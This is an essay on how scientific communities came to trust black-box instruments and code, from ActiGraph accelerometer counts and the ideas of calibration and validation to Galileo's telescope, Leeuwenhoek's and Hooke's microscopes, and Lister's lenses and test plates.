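# How scientific communities learned to trust black-box instruments and code

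## What makes an instrument or a program a black box

A black box is an instrument or program that people judge by its inputs and outputs, because they cannot inspect its workings or do not try to. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept his best lenses to himself in the seventeenth century, and researchers today draw conclusions from commercial statistics packages, climate models and neural networks whose workings few have examined. Scientists have mostly justified relying on such tools by running tests that don't require seeing inside them.

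One example of a black box was the activity monitor made by ActiGraph, which volunteers wear in health studies. Researchers have used ActiGraph's monitors more than any other device of the kind for over two decades, and by the end of 2021 more than 20,000 papers had used them. Most of this work uses a unit called the "count", which measures how much the wearer moved in a fixed interval, typically ten to sixty seconds. The company had published the method behind its early models, but not the detailed algorithm or the changes it made over the years. In July 2022, Neishabouri, Nguyen and colleagues published the steps in *Quantification of acceleration as activity counts in ActiGraph wearable* and released the code.

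How the software turns acceleration into a count affects what the count means. The software filters the acceleration signal so that movement at about 0.75 cycles a second comes through most strongly, while movement at a little over two cycles a second comes through at half strength. It then sets the weakest values to zero, caps the strongest, and adds up the results. A runner who takes 170 steps a minute moves at about 2.8 cycles a second, past the half-strength point, so counts tend to understate hard running. Nobody could tell this from the count alone. Many researchers also wrongly assumed that a count was the same unit on every maker's device.

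Before the release, Brønd and colleagues had tried to infer the algorithm by matching raw signals to the resulting counts. In everyday wear, their reconstruction differed from the company's counts by 2.2 per cent on average, but for some participants the limits of agreement were as wide as about ±150 counts per ten seconds. The errors grew with the intensity of the activity.

### Why the box is closed

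ActiGraph's algorithm was a black box only because it was secret. The published version takes up about a page, and a signal engineer can follow all of it. Publishing ends this kind of secrecy, but a company can publish one algorithm and keep another secret. In *Fourteen days free-living evaluation of an open-source algorithm for counting steps*, Holm, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2023) still had to treat ActiGraph's step counter as closed. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, give a more serious case, taken from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation suggests that a person could follow the calculation, but the owner does not let outsiders see it.

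Publishing the code helps much less when a program runs through billions of steps. In 2004, the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term *epistemic opacity* for computer simulations in which most steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". His *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008) made the definition exact. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the ones that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Essential opacity is the condition that matters for science, because no person can follow all the steps from the input to the result, even with the full code. Doboszewski and Elder apply the same point to deep neural networks, where a human could not follow either the training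 or the calculation of a single answer in reasonable time.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this definition leaves unclear what counts as a "relevant element." If we divide a simulation into a few large pieces, such as the state of the system at each date, a scientist may well know them all, and then nothing is opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart reports that Durán and Formanek instead call a computation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow, because someone might be sure that every sum is right and have no idea why the model produced a drought. Beisbart therefore proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, based on how hard it is for humans to know and understand why an outcome arises.

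Other black boxes are not hidden, and a patient person could understand them, but no one opens them. In *Science in Action*, the sociologist Bruno Latour (1987) borrowed the term from engineers, who draw a box around machinery too complicated to spell out and concern themselves with "nothing but its input and output". In Latour's example, a visiting computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris switches on an Eclipse MV/8000 computer in October 1985 and calls up a picture of the DNA double helix. Five years earlier, the machine was a tangle of cables that engineers could not keep running for more than a few seconds. In 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick did not know whether DNA had two strands or three. By 1985 people had stopped arguing about either the machine or the structure of DNA, though anyone could read about them in a manual or textbook.

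A black box in Latour's sense can be a fact as well as a machine, and the settled opinion that closes it can be mistaken. Watson took the chemical forms of two DNA bases from textbooks that all agreed, and built a wrong model on them. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared his office, then told him that the textbooks were wrong.

Most ordinary meters are closed in this way. *Galvanometers and the Many Lives of Scientific Instruments* (2019) gives the ammeter and the voltmeter as the typical cases: the user connects the wires and reads a number, and most users could not explain how the meter produced it. A device can be closed for several reasons. ActiGraph kept its algorithm secret, and many of the people who wrote those 20,000 papers probably never asked for it.

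Philosophers disagree about whether a black box deserves less trust. Some think it does, because nobody can be sure a model is right without knowing why it predicts what it does. Others, including Doboszewski and Elder, hold that a method earns trust by giving right answers most of the time, whether or not anyone understands it. The second view seems correct but incomplete, because someone still has to find out how often the answers are right.

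### Six checks on a kitchen scale

In a digital kitchen scale, a metal bar under the plate bends slightly, a sensor turns the bend into a voltage, and a chip turns the voltage into grams, but the cook sees only the display.

*Calibration* means checking an instrument's readings against known values and correcting them if necessary. A cook puts brass weights of 100 g, 500 g and 1 kg on a scale and gets readings of 102, 510 and 1,020. The scale reads 2 per cent high, so the cook divides later readings by 1.02, and a bowl of flour that reads 765 g holds 750 g. The official vocabulary of measurement, quoted in the explainer *What is a calibration?*, describes the same two steps. The first relates the standards to the readings, with the uncertainty of each, and the second uses that relation to turn new readings into results. An uncalibrated instrument can look more precise than it is. An electrometer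 that George Adams built in about 1775 has a finely etched scale and an arm that rises with electric charge, but nobody at the time could calculate how much charge a given angle represented.

Scientists use the word "calibration" inconsistently. Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013) report in *Calibration* that the pharmacologists they interviewed refused to apply it to the reference curves they prepared from known quantities of a substance, while astrophysicists readily applied it to much the same procedure with well-known stars and galaxies. Modellers often use it for adjusting a model's uncertain parameters until the output fits chosen observations, which is better called tuning.

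Suppose the cook announces that a level cup of flour weighs 125 g. If a neighbour fills another cup from another bag, weighs it on another scale and gets about 125 g, that is a *replication*, which means getting the same result from new observations. If a neighbour borrows the cook's notebook, repeats the arithmetic on the same readings and gets 125 g, that is a *reproduction*, which means getting the same result from the same data and the same calculation. Reproduction catches arithmetic errors and gaps in the record, but it would succeed even if the scale were broken. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes the same distinction and notes that disciplines use the two words in contradictory ways. By its standards, a reproduction should usually match almost to the last digit, whereas replication is a matter of degree, and 121 g might be close enough.

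In an *inter-instrument comparison*, a cook weighs one bowl on several scales and studies where the readings differ. If four scales read about 750 g and the fifth reads 790 g, the fifth needs checking. The method doesn't require knowing the bowl's true weight, so it is useful in research where no one knows the right answer yet. For the same reason, it can't show that the other four scales are right.

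*Verification* checks whether the program on the chip solves its equations correctly. In a known-answer test, an engineer feeds the chip voltages for which the right answer has already been worked out and compares that answer with the display. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) points out that a large program has too many combinations of options to try, so no number of passes proves it free of error. Verification also doesn't check the equations themselves, so it won't catch a wrong constant in the designer's formula. When Neishabouri and colleagues fed simulated noise to their open code and to the company's two products, all three returned identical counts. This shows that the three programs do the same calculation, but not that counts are a good measure of exertion.

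That other matter is *validation*, which means checking that the results match the world well enough for a stated purpose. A scale that can be off by 5 g is accurate enough for bread flour but not for 7 g of yeast. The National Research Council adds that a model is validated for one quantity at a time, since it can predict the average stress in a beam very well and the maximum poorly. A fair validation also needs objects that weren't used in the calibration. The cook should try a 300 g weight, because the correction was built to get the other three right.

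### Beyond the last known weight

The cook's brass weights stop at 1 kg. What does a reading of 3 kg mean? Suppose that the scale, besides reading 2 per cent high, has a small extra error, in kilograms, of

$$0.05\,(w-0.1)(w-0.5)(w-1)$$

where *w* is the true weight in kilograms. At each of the three brass weights one of the brackets is zero, so the calibration cannot reveal the error. Between 100 g and 1 kg it never exceeds about 2 g. At 3 kg it is 725 g. Nothing in the cook's notes distinguishes this scale from a good one.

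Testing the scale with a 3 kg weight would show whether it reads correctly at that load. An engineer who knows that the metal bar inside bends in proportion to its load up to 5 kg could extend the line with some confidence without that test. Someone who can't see inside the scale has only the known weights to go on, so not knowing how it works matters much more outside their range than within it. The professional calibration procedure for such instruments, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Calibration of Non-Automatic Weighing Instruments* (2020), usually covers the range from zero to maximum capacity and includes a separate uncertainty estimate for every point.

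Hospitals face this problem with the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. It relies on a curve that its maker fitted to readings from healthy volunteers. According to the review *Pulse Oximetry* (2026), most makers cover saturations from about 70 to 100 per cent, and the devices become unreliable below 70. In hospitals, readings this low come from the sickest patients. *Validity of pulse oximetry measures for heart rate and oxygen saturation* (2025) reports an experiment that lowered the saturation of 17 healthy people to those levels under controlled conditions. Between 55 and 70 per cent, none of the oximeters agreed with the reference values to within six percentage points.

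It is obvious when a load is outside a scale's tested range, because weight is a single number, but a simulation may have hundreds of inputs. The National Research Council observes that with that many inputs, almost any new problem lies outside the region enclosed by past observations, and that no satisfactory mathematical definition of "inside" exists for problems this complex.

### When no one has a known weight

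At the frontier of a science, there may be no known standard to test an instrument against. Scientists then face a circle that the sociologist Harry Collins called the *experimenters' regress*. They need a good instrument to find the right result, but they need to know the right result to tell whether the instrument is good.

Collins concluded that scientists break out of the circle only with the help of things other than evidence, such as reputation. Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, disagrees, following the historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin. On this view, a useful calibration uses a signal other than the one scientists are looking for. The cook avoids the circle by testing the scale with brass instead of flour. Somebody still had to weigh the brass, so there is a chain of calibrations, and Boyd accepts that in practice it ends at assumptions that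 scientists adopt provisionally and revise when results go against them. This reply works when the substitute resembles the target in the way that matters, as brass and flour do because they press on the scale's plate in the same way. The dispute over Joseph Weber's detectors was partly about whether any substitute resembled a gravitational wave closely enough.

### When agreement is evidence

A cook who has no brass weights to check a scale against might borrow thirty scales and average their readings. How much this helps depends on the *independence of errors*, the degree to which the scales go wrong for different reasons. If the scales were built by thirty factories to thirty designs, some will read high and others low, and the average will be close to the true weight. But if they all contain the same chip with the same wrong constant, they will agree on a wrong weight.

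The arithmetic is short. Let each of *n* scales have an error of variance σ², and let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of two scales: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each of the latter *r*σ² on average, divided by *n*²:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent scales numbering *m* would give an average with variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of instruments:

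$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 30 scales with *r* = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, and 30 / 9.7 is about 3.1, so the 30 scales count as about three independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because as *n* grows the effective number approaches 1/*r*, here about 3.3, and never exceeds it.

The loss is also easy to overlook. Suppose each scale is typically off by 10 g. The average of thirty scales would be off by about 1.8 g if their errors were independent, but by about 5.7 g if *r* = 0.3. The cook sees only how much the scales differ from one another, which doesn't include the error they share. In the second case, the cook would use that spread to put the uncertainty at about 1.5 g instead of 5.7 g. The readings on the bowl don't reveal *r* either. Measuring it requires objects of known weight, which the cook lacked. Without them, one has to ask who built the scales and out of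 what.

The Event Horizon Telescope, a set of radio dishes spread around the world, made the first pictures of black holes. It samples the sky so sparsely that very different images fit the same data, and each imaging program has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions. Doboszewski and Elder describe how the collaboration ran several programs under many settings and looked for features that persisted. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the images fell into four clusters, three of which showed a ring. The positions of bright spots on the ring changed with the program and settings, so the astronomers treated the spots as artefacts of the method. The agreement on the ring is good evidence that no single program's assumptions produced it, but it doesn't show whether the data were faulty, since every program used the same recordings.

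Doboszewski and Elder would accept opaque neural networks alongside these programs, but only where other methods provide an independent check. They worry more about the networks' training data than about their opacity. Some networks train on simulations of hot gas around a black hole, and no such simulation of the black hole at the center of our galaxy has yet matched all eleven observations that the collaboration tested it against. A network reproduces the faults of its training data, so two networks trained on the same simulations could agree closely just because they share the same faults.

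## Telescopes and the first microscopes, 1610 to 1700

In October 1608 the spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a Dutch patent on the telescope, and by the end of 1609 craftsmen in several Italian cities were selling cheap ones. An observer could easily check a telescope at sea by looking at a distant ship through it and waiting for the ship to come in. Galileo Galilei, who taught mathematics at Padua, built a better telescope and offered it to the rulers of Venice for use at sea. In a 1609 letter, quoted on Cabinet's Oxford teaching page *The uses of the telescope, 1609-10*, he promised that they would see enemy ships two hours before the ships were visible to the naked eye. Nobody could make the same check on the sky, so a telescope pointed at Jupiter was being used beyond the range where it had been tested.

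On 7 January 1610 Galileo saw three small stars in a line beside Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west. The next night all three were to the west. On 10 January he could find only two, both to the east. By the 11th he had concluded that they were bodies travelling with the planet, and on the 13th he found a fourth. He published the discovery in March in *Sidereus Nuncius* ("The Starry Messenger"), which included more than sixty arrangements of the moons that he had recorded on forty-four nights.

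The book also gives a way to test a telescope's magnification. The observer draws two circles, one with twenty times the diameter of the other, and fixes both to the same wall. The observer then looks at the small circle through the telescope with one eye and at the large one directly with the other. If they appear the same size, the telescope magnifies twenty times, the minimum Galileo thought adequate. The test is sound, but it checks only magnification. A telescope could pass it and still surround a bright star with false lights, a fault that would be hard to notice on a sunlit wall.

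Galileo did not tell his readers how he ground his lenses, what their focal lengths were, or that he covered the badly shaped edge of the front lens with a ring. The historian Mario Biagioli argues in *Replication or Monopoly?* that Galileo kept quiet because he thought others would repeat his observations too easily and then beat him to the next discovery. Galileo wrote to a correspondent in Paris on 24 May 1610, in a letter printed in his *Lettere*, that he had tried the telescope a hundred thousand times on a hundred thousand stars and other objects. Even a small fraction of those trials would have shown him whether the telescope made small companions appear beside every bright light, but his readers had only his word that he had done them.

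### Two nights at Bologna

On 24 and 25 April 1610 Galileo showed Jupiter to a group in Bologna that included Giovanni Magini, the professor of mathematics, and Magini's assistant Martin Horky. The demonstration went badly, and Horky wrote to Johannes Kepler, the emperor's mathematician in Prague, that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly things but failed in the sky, where fixed stars appeared double. He also boasted that he had secretly made a cast of the front lens. Galileo left on the morning of the 26th. Horky took this for a retreat, but Biagioli thinks Galileo had to return to Padua to teach because his Easter holiday was over.

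Horky's objection was a good one. If the telescope could turn one star into two, it could also show lights that weren't there, even if it worked well on earthly objects. But Horky also published what he saw near Jupiter: two spots on the first night and all four on the second. Biagioli points out that Galileo's log has the same arrangements for the same nights. So a hostile observer saw the lights where Galileo saw them, which makes it very unlikely that Galileo imagined them. It doesn't show that the lights were in the sky, because both men were looking through the same lenses.

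Two nights were too few for Magini and Horky to recognize the dots they saw near Jupiter as moons, especially through an instrument they had good reason to distrust. Galileo himself had watched the dots for several nights before he stopped thinking they were fixed stars.

### Kepler and the Roman Jesuits

Kepler had endorsed Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons in print in the spring of 1610 without seeing them, since the emperor's telescopes were too weak. In August he begged Galileo for a better one. Galileo replied that his best was now in the grand duke of Tuscany's gallery and sent nothing. Kepler instead watched the moons from 30 August to 9 September through a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. His report meant that a second skilled astronomer, in another country, had seen the moons through a second telescope. But Galileo had made both telescopes, so any fault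 that came from his way of making lenses could have been in both.

By late May, Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no background in astronomy, had already built his own telescope and seen Jupiter's moons with it. The Jesuit mathematicians of the Roman College then used telescopes that Santini sent them, and others made by their student Paolo Lembo and improved by their colleague Christoph Grienberger. Galileo had given them no instrument, only advice to build a steady mount. After they had looked on several nights in late November, their senior astronomer, Christoph Clavius, told Santini that they weren't sure whether the lights were planets. They kept recording positions, and on 17 December Clavius wrote to Galileo that the lights were planets, because they changed their places around Jupiter.

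The Jesuits' confirmation was the strongest of 1610. They used lenses made by other people and didn't share Galileo's belief that the Earth goes round the Sun, so their errors were about as independent of his as anyone's could be. Galileo told Clavius on 30 December that the letter had won over some doubters, but that the most stubborn thought it was forged or that Clavius had written it to please Galileo.

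In May 1611 Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, explained why the long run of observations mattered so much. If a telescope is pointed at the same planet in the same way, a flaw in the glass should produce the same false lights each time. It can't put three of them to the west one evening and arrange them differently on another. Galileo made the point as a joke, offering 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet and no others. The argument was useful because it required no theory of how a telescope works, and Biagioli notes that nobody at the time, Galileo included, seemed able to give a full one.

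Galileo's records of Jupiter's moons pass a much harder test than anyone could have given them in 1610. A modern fit to 64 of his sketches recovers the moons' periods with a precision of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and almost no bias. It puts the outermost orbit about 12 per cent too small, but the results still follow the law Kepler published in 1619, that the square of a moon's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the planet. We would not expect that pattern if a defect in the lens had produced the moons.

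Valerio's argument shows that something outside the telescope is causing the changes, but not what it is. Galileo had also seen bright points appear in the dark part of our own Moon and grow until they joined the lit part, and he took them for mountain tops catching the sunrise. The Jesuits agreed that the Moon appeared very uneven, but Clavius thought it more likely that the Moon was smooth, with some parts denser than others. Better telescopes alone would not have settled this disagreement quickly, because the two sides agreed about what they saw.

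### Eight witnesses from Delft

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, made microscopes with a single tiny lens held between two brass plates. In October 1676 he wrote to the Royal Society in London that he had seen enormous numbers of tiny animals in water, including water in which he had steeped pepper. He didn't explain how he made his best lenses or how he used them.

Leeuwenhoek sent testimonials to support his claim. *Validity of Process*, a page on the research site Lens on Leeuwenhoek, quotes the Society's minutes, which describe the eight witnesses as "two ministers, a public notary, and other persons of good credit". Some estimated that they had seen 10,000 animals in a drop the size of a millet seed, others 30,000 and others 45,000. The spread suggests that they were guessing the number, but even the lowest estimate implies that there was something to see.

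The testimonials were good evidence that Leeuwenhoek was honest, but much weaker evidence that the animals existed, because the witnesses had looked at his water through his microscopes. Horky had been in the same position with Galileo's telescope at Bologna, though he was less friendly. A lawyer's good reputation also did little to help him tell a living thing from a drifting speck.

### Hooke's three attempts

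The Society wanted to see the animals for itself. In the spring of 1677 it asked Nehemiah Grew, a physician who studied plants under the microscope, to show them to its members, but he failed. In October it turned to Robert Hooke, its curator of experiments, whose illustrated book *Micrographia* had made the microscope famous in 1665. The minutes reprinted in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke's Three Tries* show what he changed from week to week.

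On 1 November Hooke brought very thin glass pipes, some a tenth as wide as a hair. He suspected that Leeuwenhoek put his water in such pipes, because a filled pipe acts as a second magnifying glass. Hooke filled his with ordinary pump water and saw no animals. The members ordered pepper-water and a better microscope for the next meeting.

On 8 November he had both, along with thinner pipes and a new stand that let in light from any side. He had steeped whole black pepper in rainwater for two or three days, but again nobody saw anything.

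On 15 November Hooke showed the members nine- or ten-day-old pepper-water full of tiny animals "swimming to and fro". They looked like clear, egg-shaped bubbles and moved with the big end first. Through a glass that magnified about 100,000 times in volume, they appeared as big as a mite, so the members judged them to be about 100,000 times smaller than one. That makes them about 46 times shorter. If the mite was half a millimetre long, the animals were about a hundredth of a millimetre, a reasonable size for a single-celled creature.

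Nine named men, including the architect Christopher Wren and Grew himself, saw the tiny animals Leeuwenhoek had reported, and the Royal Society's minutes conclude that there was "no longer any doubt" of the discovery. Lens on Leeuwenhoek interprets this as showing that the word of respectable witnesses no longer counted. That seems too strong, since the Society still recorded a list of respectable witnesses, though these men had looked through a microscope that Leeuwenhoek had never handled.

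### Why the first attempts failed

In *Microscopium* (1678), Hooke described his failed attempts to see Leeuwenhoek's animals. He had been certain beforehand that his microscope could show much smaller things. When he saw no animals, he wondered whether his microscope was worse than Leeuwenhoek's after all, whether the light was unsuitable, whether November was the wrong season, or whether Holland bred such creatures better than England did. He thought it most likely that the animals had not yet appeared in the water.

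Hooke didn't mention the possibility that Leeuwenhoek was wrong, but the evidence on 8 November fitted that explanation just as well. Anyone who expects to see the animals is assuming that they exist, that the lens is good enough, that the light is right and that the water is ready. A blank result shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Hooke was caught in the experimenters' regress, because the obvious way to prove that his microscope could show the animals was to see them.

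Hooke succeeded by looking at the same water again. The dates in the minutes fit a single batch. The pepper had steeped for two or three days on 8 November and nine or ten on the 15th, so it went into the water on about the 5th or 6th. In his own account, Hooke went back to "the said water" after five or six days, on a warm day, and found vast numbers of animals. He calls it river water, where the minutes have rainwater. He mentions trying other lights and lenses only after that. The age of the water is therefore the best explanation for the second failure, though the warm day may have helped him succeed.

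Hooke's failure to see the animals in fresh pepper-water turned out to be useful, because if his microscope had been producing them, it should have produced them there too. Valerio had made the same argument about Jupiter. Hooke hadn't planned the comparison, and it would be stronger if he had recorded exactly which lens he used each time.

The members disagreed about what they had seen, as the Jesuits had disagreed with Galileo about the Moon. Hooke's notes of the meeting, transcribed in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke finally succeeded in replicating Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals*, describe a long debate about whether the pepper and water had generated the animals or the animals had hatched from eggs that fell from the air. Wren proposed baking the pepper first to kill any eggs.

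Hooke had confirmed the claim without learning how Leeuwenhoek did it. He complained in 1678 that Leeuwenhoek wouldn't share his method, "for reasons best known to himself", and published his own method so that others could look too. According to *The unseen world*, a 2015 essay on Leeuwenhoek's paper, people might easily have dismissed Leeuwenhoek as a charlatan without this support. William Croone, one of the nine witnesses, nominated him as a fellow of the Society in 1680.

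### Looking between the brass plates

The secret outlived Leeuwenhoek because the plates cover almost all of the lens, leaving a hole between half a millimetre and a millimetre wide. He made more than 500 microscopes, but few survive, and nobody wants to take one apart. In *Neutron tomography of Van Leeuwenhoek's microscopes* (2021), Cocquyt, Zhou and colleagues saw the whole lens by placing a microscope in a beam of neutrons from the research reactor at Delft. They took images from many angles, which a computer combined into a three-dimensional model. X-rays work poorly because the brass absorbs much more of them than the glass does. Neutrons interact with the nuclei of atoms instead of their electrons, which gives a better contrast between brass and glass. The scans took 15 hours and resolved details of about 0.15 mm.

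The team scanned two microscopes. One magnifies 118 times and has a lentil-shaped lens, 2.7 mm across and 1.5 mm thick, with the sharp rim that grinding leaves. After an early scan, the researchers had announced in TU Delft's *Mystery of superior Leeuwenhoek microscope solved after 350 years* that Leeuwenhoek had no exotic method and was just very good at grinding. The other microscope magnifies 266 times, more than any other that survives, and its lens is a glass ball 1.3 mm wide with a tiny stem still attached. An earlier researcher, van Zuylen, had suggested that Leeuwenhoek made this lens by a secret glass-blowing technique. But melting the end of a thin glass thread in a flame produces a ball on a stem, and Hooke had published that method in 1678, calling it "exceeding easie".

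The lens can still separate details 1.35 thousandths of a millimetre apart, close to the theoretical limit of about 1.0 for a lens and opening of that size. Cocquyt and colleagues attribute this to careful workmanship and well-chosen openings in the plates. They also argue that Leeuwenhoek kept quiet to hide how much he owed to Hooke.

The evidence for the lens is much better than the evidence for the motive. Leeuwenhoek was already withholding his methods when he began writing to the Society in 1673, five years before Hooke published that version of the recipe. Hooke had described a similar recipe in *Micrographia*, so an earlier debt is possible, but Leeuwenhoek would also have kept his methods secret if he wanted to stay ahead of his rivals, as Galileo did. The 266-power microscope can be traced back only to the 1840s. If its lens does follow the 1678 recipe, Leeuwenhoek can't have used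 it to see the animals he reported in 1676.

### "A single votary"

Hooke's success didn't create a community of microscopists. In a lecture of February 1692, quoted in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke*, he complained that the microscope had been reduced "almost to a single votary, which is Mr. Leeuwenhoek". He said everyone else he knew of used it for amusement. The people who had once promoted such work were dead or gone, he said, and the younger ones believed there was nothing left to find and no money in finding it.

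Hardly anyone was left to check Leeuwenhoek's later reports. The Society's journal had printed none of his letters for seven years, and he was publishing them himself. Compound microscopes blurred and coloured the image with every extra lens, and they took more than a century to match his single-lens ones. Hooke was sure that far more remained to be discovered than anyone had yet seen, and he blamed the neglect of microscopy on a lack of "the inquisitive Genius of the present Age".

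## Test objects, theory and standards, 1820 to 1900

A century after Hooke's complaint, the compound microscope still gave blurred images with coloured fringes. Some anatomists did not use it even when it could have helped them, while others trusted images that they shouldn't have.

Xavier Bichat, the Paris anatomist who founded histology, the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800 and relied on dissection and chemical tests instead. "When people observe in conditions of obscurity each sees in his own way," he wrote, as quoted by the philosopher Ian Hacking in *Microscopes* (1983). Henri Milne-Edwards did use a microscope, and in 1823 he reported that all tissues, whatever their origin, consisted of globules about 1/300 mm wide. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, blames this result entirely on his lenses. Milne-Edwards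 soon modified it, but other observers went on finding globules. Hacking thinks that Bichat's ban was sensible at the time. It prevented him from seeing the fine structure of tissues, but it also kept him from being misled by the globules.

### Lister's lenses

A simple lens bends blue light more than red, so the colours focus at different distances and a white point gets a coloured fringe. This is *chromatic aberration*. In *spherical aberration*, a lens with a spherical surface bends the rays near its edge too strongly, so they focus closer to the lens than the central rays do. A related fault, *coma*, smears a point into a comet shape. Makers reduced all three kinds of blur with a small hole behind the lens that blocked the outer rays.

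Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who worked on lenses in his spare time, recognised that the hole caused a different fault. A lens that accepts only a narrow cone of light turns each bright point into a small disc, and the discs of neighbouring points run together. Lister (1830) wrote in *On Some Properties in Achromatic Object-Glasses* that the resulting spottiness looked so much like globules that people had based theories of organic matter on an "optical illusion".

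Opticians already knew how to remove most of the colour fringes by joining a convex lens of ordinary glass to a concave lens of flint glass, which offsets the first lens's colour errors. They had done this for telescopes by 1760, but the tiny lenses of a microscope were much harder to shape. In 1824 the physicist Augustin Fresnel found that above a magnification of 200 the newest colour-corrected microscopes were no better than uncorrected ones.

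Lister studied how the blur of such a pair changes as the object moves along its axis. The spherical aberration disappears at two distances on the same side of the lens. Between them the flint glass corrects too much, and outside them too little. The coma points outward from the centre of the view when the object is at the far distance, and inward when it is at the near one. Lister therefore placed the specimen at the near point of one pair and set a second pair behind it, so that light entered the second as if it came from that pair's far point. Neither pair then added spherical aberration, and their comas cancelled. Because each pair did only part of the bending, the combination could accept a much wider cone of light. Lister's best trial set accepted a cone of 50 degrees, compared with about 20 for a good single lens of the time.

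He also described how to measure that cone without taking the microscope apart. The user lays the microscope flat on a sheet of paper, sets a candle a few yards away, and swings the tube to one side until the candlelight fills exactly half the view. The user marks the tube's position, swings it to the other side until the opposite half is lit, and marks it again. The angle between the two marks is the width of the cone.

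### What Hodgkin and Lister saw

In 1827 Lister and Thomas Hodgkin, a physician at Guy's Hospital in London, reported that muscle and other tissues contained fibres and no globules. They also reported that red blood cells had no central nucleus. According to Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography*, Lister and Hodgkin recognised that these cells are discs, concave on both sides.

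Bracegirdle tested a surviving microscope that was made for Lister in 1826. An X-ray showed a single group of three lenses, without the second group that Lister's arrangement needs. The lens is weak, but it has almost no colour or spherical error. Bracegirdle photographed muscle through it, and the stripes came out clearly. His sample was a modern stained slice with much more contrast than anything Hodgkin and Lister had, but he thinks they would still have seen that muscle was fibrous.

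Bracegirdle supposes that the microscope once had a stronger lens, now lost, built on the two-distance principle. This is unlikely for the 1827 observations, because Lister wrote in January 1830 that the study which led him to the principle had begun two years earlier. A well-made ordinary corrected lens was probably enough to get rid of the globules.

It did not persuade everyone. In 1829 a reviewer of *Elements of General Anatomy* had complained that equally honest and acute observers contradicted one another, which made all their observations suspect. Hodgkin repeated in his *Lectures on the Morbid Anatomy of the Serous and Mucous Membranes* that the globules were an illusion, and that Lister's microscope was far better than any before it. His reviewer answered in July 1837 that other skilled people had seen globules inside the fibres. If an illusion had fooled them, the reviewer said,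 every microscopic finding would be equally doubtful, so the question had to stay open. In 1842 the physiologist Martin Barry wrote in *On Fibre* that his colleagues still differed widely on the question.

The reviewer faced the experimenters' regress. Lister's microscope was the better one if tissue was made of fibres, but that was the question in dispute. The two sides needed to look at an object whose structure they already agreed on.

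### Scales, shells and ruled glass

Microscopists compared instruments by viewing specimens with fine detail, which they called *test objects*. The physician C. R. Goring and the optician Andrew Pritchard took the idea from astronomers, who judged telescopes by whether they could separate close double stars. A collector's page called *Test Objects* gives Goring's list of 1827, which includes bat's hair and the wing scales of the cabbage butterfly. From the 1840s, microscopists preferred diatoms, single-celled algae whose glassy shells carry rows of very fine markings. A user could compare two microscopes by seeing which one showed the markings, without knowing how either maker had shaped the lenses. In 1867 the botanists Carl Nägeli and Simon Schwendener recommended test objects because these saved the user from examining every peculiarity of construction.

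A comparison of two microscopes is fair only if both users look at the same markings. Abbott reported in *Nobert's Test Plate, Moller's Diatom Type Slide, and Modern Microscopes* (1869) that some specimens of *Amphipleura pellucida*, a favourite diatom, had 34 lines in a thousandth of an inch and others 80. A much worse lens could therefore resolve the lines on a coarse specimen. Lister had already warned in 1830 that the only safe way to choose between two good microscopes was to put the same specimen under both, with the same magnification and light.

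Lighting mattered as much as the lens. Fine lines often appeared only when light came in at a slant from one side, so the lamp or the observer could be responsible when the lines didn't appear. Lister also warned that even some good lenses show nonexistent lines when the light comes from certain directions. Some users doubted that a lens good at showing fine lines was good for anything else. In 1857 a reviewer of a popular handbook observed that makers competing over test objects could sacrifice equally valuable qualities. The conference paper *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy* (2026) notes that people also used test objects to train beginners and entertain guests, so not every use of a famous test object was a careful test.

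Friedrich Adolph Nobert, an instrument maker in Pomerania, tried to remove the variation between specimens. From 1845 he sold glass plates on which he had ruled bands of parallel lines, each band finer than the last. His first plate had ten bands, with lines from about 2.3 down to 0.56 micrometres apart. A later plate had nineteen bands, and its finest lines were 0.23 micrometres apart. Nobert stated the spacing of each band, so a plate worked as a known-answer test. A microscope that showed a band's lines correctly could resolve that spacing.

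Nobert kept secret how he ruled his test plates, so the standard for judging microscopes was itself a black box. Nägeli and Schwendener were certain that no machine could rule two identical plates. Nobody could check the finest bands by eye, because the only instruments that might show them were the microscopes being tested.

### Counting the lines

In 1868 two Americans, Charles Stodder and R. C. Greenleaf, announced that they had seen the nineteenth band of a Nobert plate "satisfactorily". They hadn't counted its lines, and Stodder thought that nobody could. J. J. Woodward, a US Army surgeon, tried to show that the lines could be counted. *Remarks on the nineteen-band Test-plate of Nobert* (1868) describes how he projected the image onto a glass plate in a dark room and moved a magnifier marked with a black dot from line to line.

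Woodward counted steadily more lines across the first fifteen bands, from 7 to 46, and judged these lines real. Beyond the fifteenth band, he and his colleague E. Curtis could photograph sharp lines that were false. Nobert had ruled 51 lines in the seventeenth band, but one photograph showed 30 and another showed 40.

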